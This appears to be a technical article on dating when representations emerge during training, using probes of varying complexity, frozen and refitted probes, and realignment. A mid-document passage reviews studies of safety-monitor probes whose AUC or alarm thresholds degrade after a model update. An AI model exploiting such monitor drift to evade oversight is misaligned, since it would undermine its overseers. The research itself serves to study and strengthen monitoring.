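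| Language | One-hot | Random | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

In English, BERT leads fastText by 0.17 on parsing but by only 0.04 on parts of speech (0.79 against 0.75). Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead. Even on parsing, the one-hot encoding does best when the linear probes are most tightly restricted.

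The last move in Othello gives little information about the colour of most squares, so simple and complex probes can differ in accuracy. In this respect, predicting a world state is more like parsing than part-of-speech tagging.

### Onset as a function of complexity

Across checkpoints, accuracy becomes a function of two variables, *A*(*t*, *c*), where *t* is the training step and *c* the complexity of the probe. With a threshold *a*, the onset is a curve:

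*T*(*c*) = the first step *t* at which *A*(*t*, *c*) ≥ *a*

Here is an invented example for a task with three possible answers, where guessing gives 33%. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Probe | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 | Onset at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 linear | 35 | 36 | 60 | 90 | 100,000 |
| Full linear | 45 | 50 | 82 | 95 | 100,000 |
| Small MLP | 70 | 78 | 91 | 96 | 10,000 |
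| Large MLP | 92 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 0 |

All four dates are correct for their own probes. A large MLP could compute the property from the model's representation before the model had any training, a small MLP could do so by step 10,000, and a single weighted sum was enough by step 100,000.

Each column of the table also shows the simplest probe that reaches 90% at that step. This is the large MLP at steps 0 and 1,000, the small MLP at step 10,000 and the rank-1 probe at step 100,000. Listing these probes describes how the property became easier to read without choosing any one step as the onset.

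If each family of probes contains all the simpler families and the researcher finds the best probe in each, *T*(*c*) can't rise with complexity. In practice, a larger probe sometimes overfits and scores lower, which can make *T*(*c*) rise. Using the best accuracy among all probes up to complexity *c* prevents this, but the researcher should choose that probe on validation data, because the highest of many test scores is likely to overstate the probe's accuracy.

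The onset step still depends on the onset rule. With a 70% threshold, the onset steps from the simplest probe to the most complex are 100,000, 10,000, 0 and 0. With a 95% threshold, the rank-1 probe has no onset and the other three have theirs at step 100,000. If onset is defined as the steepest rise per unit of log time, excluding step 0, it occurs at step 100,000 for the rank-1 probe and the large MLP, and at step 10,000 for the other two. The large MLP's onset step under that rule depends on a gain of two points instead of one, a difference that could easily be noise.

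An onset of 0 means only that the score had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint. For this reason, Ravulapalli and Chadha couldn't date the onset for a task in which the prompt assigns an item to each of several names and later asks for one of the items. Their probe already scored 0.261 on the first public checkpoint of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model, above the 0.167 expected from picking one of the six listed items at random. Accuracy later rose to 0.972.

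### Reading the shape of the change

In the invented table, the rank-1 probe gains 55 points of accuracy over training, the full linear probe 50, the small MLP 26 and the large MLP 4. Large gains for the simple probes with little change for the most complex one suggest that training reorganised the representation. The large MLP could decode the property from the activations throughout training, and training put it into a form that simpler probes can read.

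Suppose the large MLP had instead scored 40, 52, 85 and 96, with the small MLP below it at every step until the last. All the rows would then rise, and we could conclude that more information had become decodable by the probes tested. The total information might still not have increased, because a larger probe, or the large MLP trained on more labels, might have had a flat curve.

If a large MLP probe can compute the property from step 0, its accuracy can't show when the network began to compute it too. Only simpler probes can indicate this, and even they can't distinguish a network that has begun to compute the property from one that has made the inputs to that computation easier to use.

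The curve for Othello with colour labels differs from both of these. In Li and colleagues' results, accuracy rises over training almost entirely for the most complex probes, but the labels turned out to be the cause. When only the complex probes improve, it is worth trying other labels before drawing conclusions about the representation's format.

### A sweep of probe widths in a robot policy

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They tested whether its activations encode task progress, defined as the share of time left before the robot finishes. On one layer of the fine-tuned network, they fitted a linear probe and MLPs with 32 to 1,024 hidden units, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. Even the widest probes performed much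 better with true labels than with shuffled ones, and they concluded that progress is a meaningful property of that layer.

Their control is weaker than it looks. They shuffled the labels across all observations and kept whole robot runs out of the training data, so no probe can predict the shuffled labels for new runs. If progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best a probe of any width can do is always answer 0.5, which gives an average error of 0.25. Any probe that predicts the true labels well would therefore show a large gap between its true-label and shuffled-label errors on held-out runs, even if it had learned the task by itself. The error on the shuffled training labels would be more useful because it shows how much a probe of each width can memorise.

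In a separate comparison, Bhardwaj and colleagues used only a linear probe but varied the stage of training. They tested PaliGemma (the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built), π0.5 after general robot training, and π0.5 after fine-tuning on the tasks in question. The probe could decode progress at every stage. It performed much better after general robot training, while fine-tuning made little difference. They attributed the feature to general robot training.

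This is a coarse onset date for one probe. Running the width sweep on PaliGemma as well could have shown what changed. If a wide MLP did as well on PaliGemma as on π0.5, that would mean robot training mainly reorganised information that was already there. If every width did worse on PaliGemma, that would mean robot training made more of the information decodable.

A sweep of widths also can't show what a probe responds to. The linear probe explained 95% of the variance in progress, but changing the object named in the instruction hardly affected its predictions. It had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone.

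### Frozen probes as the end of the axis

The complexity axis extends below a rank-1 probe to a point where the researcher fits nothing. A probe trained on one checkpoint and then frozen is at this point for every other checkpoint. It can't relearn the task, so a high score means that the network still represents the property in the same format.

A researcher can date a representation by fitting a probe to the final network and applying it to earlier checkpoints. If the full linear probe in the invented table were frozen at step 100,000, it would score 95% there and at most 82% at step 10,000, assuming no linear probe can do better than 82% at that step. The frozen probe's onset would mark when the representation reaches its final format. With the same threshold, this can't come before the onset of a linear probe refitted at each checkpoint.

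A test that doesn't train a probe doesn't necessarily give a late date. Besides training linear probes for grammar, Liu and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa scored grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical versions of them. Most of these tests reached 97% of their best performance at least as quickly as the linear probes did. But because they measure the model's output, they don't show when a particular format appeared in the activations.

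Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes as a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went through reinforcement learning on code. Both probes started at 0.864. The frozen probe fell to 0.714 and the refitted one to 0.792. They warn that these scores don't justify counting the refitted probe's fall of 0.072 as lost information and the frozen probe's additional fall of 0.078 as rotation, meaning that the same information had moved to other directions.

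A simplified two-way task shows why. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the average activations for the two classes are 2*r* apart. A refitted linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(*r*), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. To match the scores above, *r* has to fall from 1.10 to 0.81. If the direction that separates the classes also turns by an angle θ, the frozen probe's accuracy is Φ(*r* cos θ), which is 0.714 for a turn of 46°.

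But the same score can arise without any rotation. If all the activations shift by an amount *b* along the probe's direction, its boundary is no longer in the middle, and its accuracy is

[Φ(*r* + *b*) + Φ(*r* − *b*)] / 2

With *b* = 0.88, this is also 0.714. The two refitted scores and the frozen one are the same in both cases.

The drop in the refitted probe's score is also ambiguous. The network may have lost information, or it may have encoded some of it in a form that no linear probe can read, such as the product of two signs. Refitting an MLP at the same checkpoints would help distinguish these cases, because its score should stay about the same in the second. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because another analysis in the same paper found no trend for a refitted probe during this training.

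### Between frozen and refitted

Researchers can separate some of these causes by keeping the probe frozen and aligning the new activations with the old ones in increasingly flexible ways. They can first shift the new activations to match the old average, then also allow rotation, and then allow any affine map, which can stretch them too. They fit each map to pairs of activations that the two checkpoints produce for the same input, so they need no labels.

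A shift in average activations can matter a great deal on its own. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes used as safety monitors after the underlying model was updated. Refitting the probes changed the median AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by no more than 0.01, but the frozen probes' decision thresholds gave the wrong rate of false alarms. Correcting only the average activations achieved about 76% of the improvement from correcting both their average and their spread.

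Longer training moves the activations further. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), explained variance between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model was −0.86 without realignment, which is worse than predicting the average. A fitted rotation raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.907 within one checkpoint, so rotation accounted for much of the difference but not all of it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar result with frozen probes, whose scores fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, while an affine map restored all of it in all nine cases. The affine map had to stretch or skew the activations in roughly 16 to 64 directions to do this.

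Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen linear probes on two finished language models after fine-tuning and after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, compared with about 2% for quantization. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the retrained probes also suggest that most of the loss was drift rather than erasure.

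In another case Dingeto describes, the training objective pushed a network's activations towards their own reconstructions, and even newly fitted linear probes lost accuracy. Dingeto concluded that the information was gone, but linear probes alone can't rule out that it had changed to a nonlinear format. A sweep that included MLPs would have been stronger evidence.

Most of these results come from finished models, where the property already existed before the update. Realigning an early checkpoint to the final one is also risky because the final activations contain the world state. Fitting a map to them can amount to training on state labels, so a flexible map could learn to compute the state from the early activations. An affine map followed by a frozen linear probe can compute only what a linear probe on the early activations could, but a nonlinear map does not have this limit.

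### Choosing the complexity axis

The measure of complexity can change which representation scores higher. For Finnish parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.90 for fastText and 0.86 for BERT when complexity is measured by nuclear norm. When it is measured by rank, fastText scores 0.78 and BERT 0.80.

Rank has the advantage that it doesn't change when a network's activations grow. With the nuclear norm, as with other penalties on large weights, growing activations shift the whole curve towards the simple end unless the researcher rescales them first.

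Rank is too coarse a measure for some tasks, however. A probe for one Othello square has three outputs, and softmax depends only on the differences between them, so at most two weighted sums of the activations affect its predictions. A single probe for all 64 squares would allow ranks up to 128, but a low-rank version would have to predict many squares from a few shared sums. That would test whether the board has a compact encoding rather than whether each square is easy to read.

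Measuring complexity by how well a probe memorises shuffled labels puts linear probes and MLPs on the same axis, but a probe's position on that axis depends on the activations. Suppose an MLP with 64 hidden units memorises half of the shuffled labels at step 1,000, but only 30% at step 10,000 because the activations have collapsed into fewer dimensions. Keeping 64 units holds the probe's architecture constant, while increasing to, say, 256 units to get back to 50% holds its measured capacity constant. The representation can seem to appear at different steps depending on this choice, so researchers should report which one they made.

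### What one number hides

A single hypervolume per checkpoint would reduce the onset curve to a single date again. In the invented table, if each of the four probes gets an equal share of the axis, the area for a checkpoint is the average of its column. It rises from 60.5 at step 0 to 64.3, 81.8 and 94.3 at the later checkpoints.

A checkpoint with accuracies of 81, 82, 82 and 82 would have the same area as step 10,000, where they are 60, 82, 91 and 94. At the first checkpoint, the rank-1 probe, which uses a single weighted sum, is nearly as accurate as the other probes, but at step 10,000 it is 34 points behind the large MLP. The main reason to measure the curve is to see this difference, which the area doesn't show.

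The area also depends on how the axis is scaled. Suppose the network has 512 activations per position, the small MLP has 16 hidden units and the large one has 1,024. The four probes then have 515, 1,536, 8,240 and 527,360 weights. If the axis is the number of weights, the small MLP is the best available probe across 98% of the axis, so its score nearly determines the area. With a threshold of 75%, the onset is at step 1,000 on this axis and at step 10,000 when each probe gets an equal share of the axis.

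Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting only the hypervolume, and their results for Basque parts of speech show why. With the nuclear norm as the complexity axis, BERT's hypervolume is 0.85 and the one-hot encoding's is 0.84. But they found that either fastText or the one-hot encoding beat BERT at every level of complexity, so BERT is never the best choice even though its hypervolume is larger than the one-hot encoding's.

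### Cost

Pimentel and colleagues fitted 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs for each combination of language, encoding and task. Fitting the MLPs again on shuffled labels brings this to 200 fits. Repeating this at 60 checkpoints would take 12,000 fits for a single layer and property.

A study of onset can use fewer probe fits. The network has to run only once per checkpoint, because every probe can use the same stored activations. Five or six levels of complexity are enough to see whether the top or the bottom of the curve moves. For each level, a researcher could fit a probe at the middle checkpoint, decide which half contains the threshold crossing, and repeat within that half, which takes about six fits for 60 checkpoints. This works only if the score rises steadily. The search could settle on the wrong checkpoint with curves like those from Jin and Rinard's Karel model, which started high,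 dipped and rose again.

Starting each probe from the weights it had at the previous checkpoint would also save time. But if the probe trains for a fixed number of steps at each checkpoint, it has an advantage at later checkpoints because it has trained for more steps in total. Training a new probe from scratch at each checkpoint avoids this but takes longer.

### No full curve for a world state yet

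No published study appears to have probed for a world state across both training steps and a full range of probe complexity. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* plots probe results across training steps, but uses only one family of sparse linear probes. A second training run gave very similar patterns. Li and colleagues adapted this plot format for Othello-GPT, replacing the training step with the number of hidden units in the probe. Accuracy rose with the number of units and was highest in the middle layers. They tested an untrained network and two trained ones, but no checkpoints in between.

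Jin and Rinard come closest to a full curve. They refitted three probes of different sizes for the Karel robot at every snapshot. But this gives only three points on the complexity axis, and the programs they probed changed during training.

Othello would be a practical place to try plotting these curves. Fitting six probes on each of eight layers at 60 checkpoints takes 2,880 fits for one set of labels. One fit per combination may be enough, since Li and colleagues repeated their probes 100 times and the error rates had standard deviations of 0.10 points or less. Most of the results for the untrained and fully trained networks are already known. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, it is unknown whether an MLP probe would improve well before the linear probe or whether the two would improve together. The MLP would improve first if the network initially represented the board nonlinearly.
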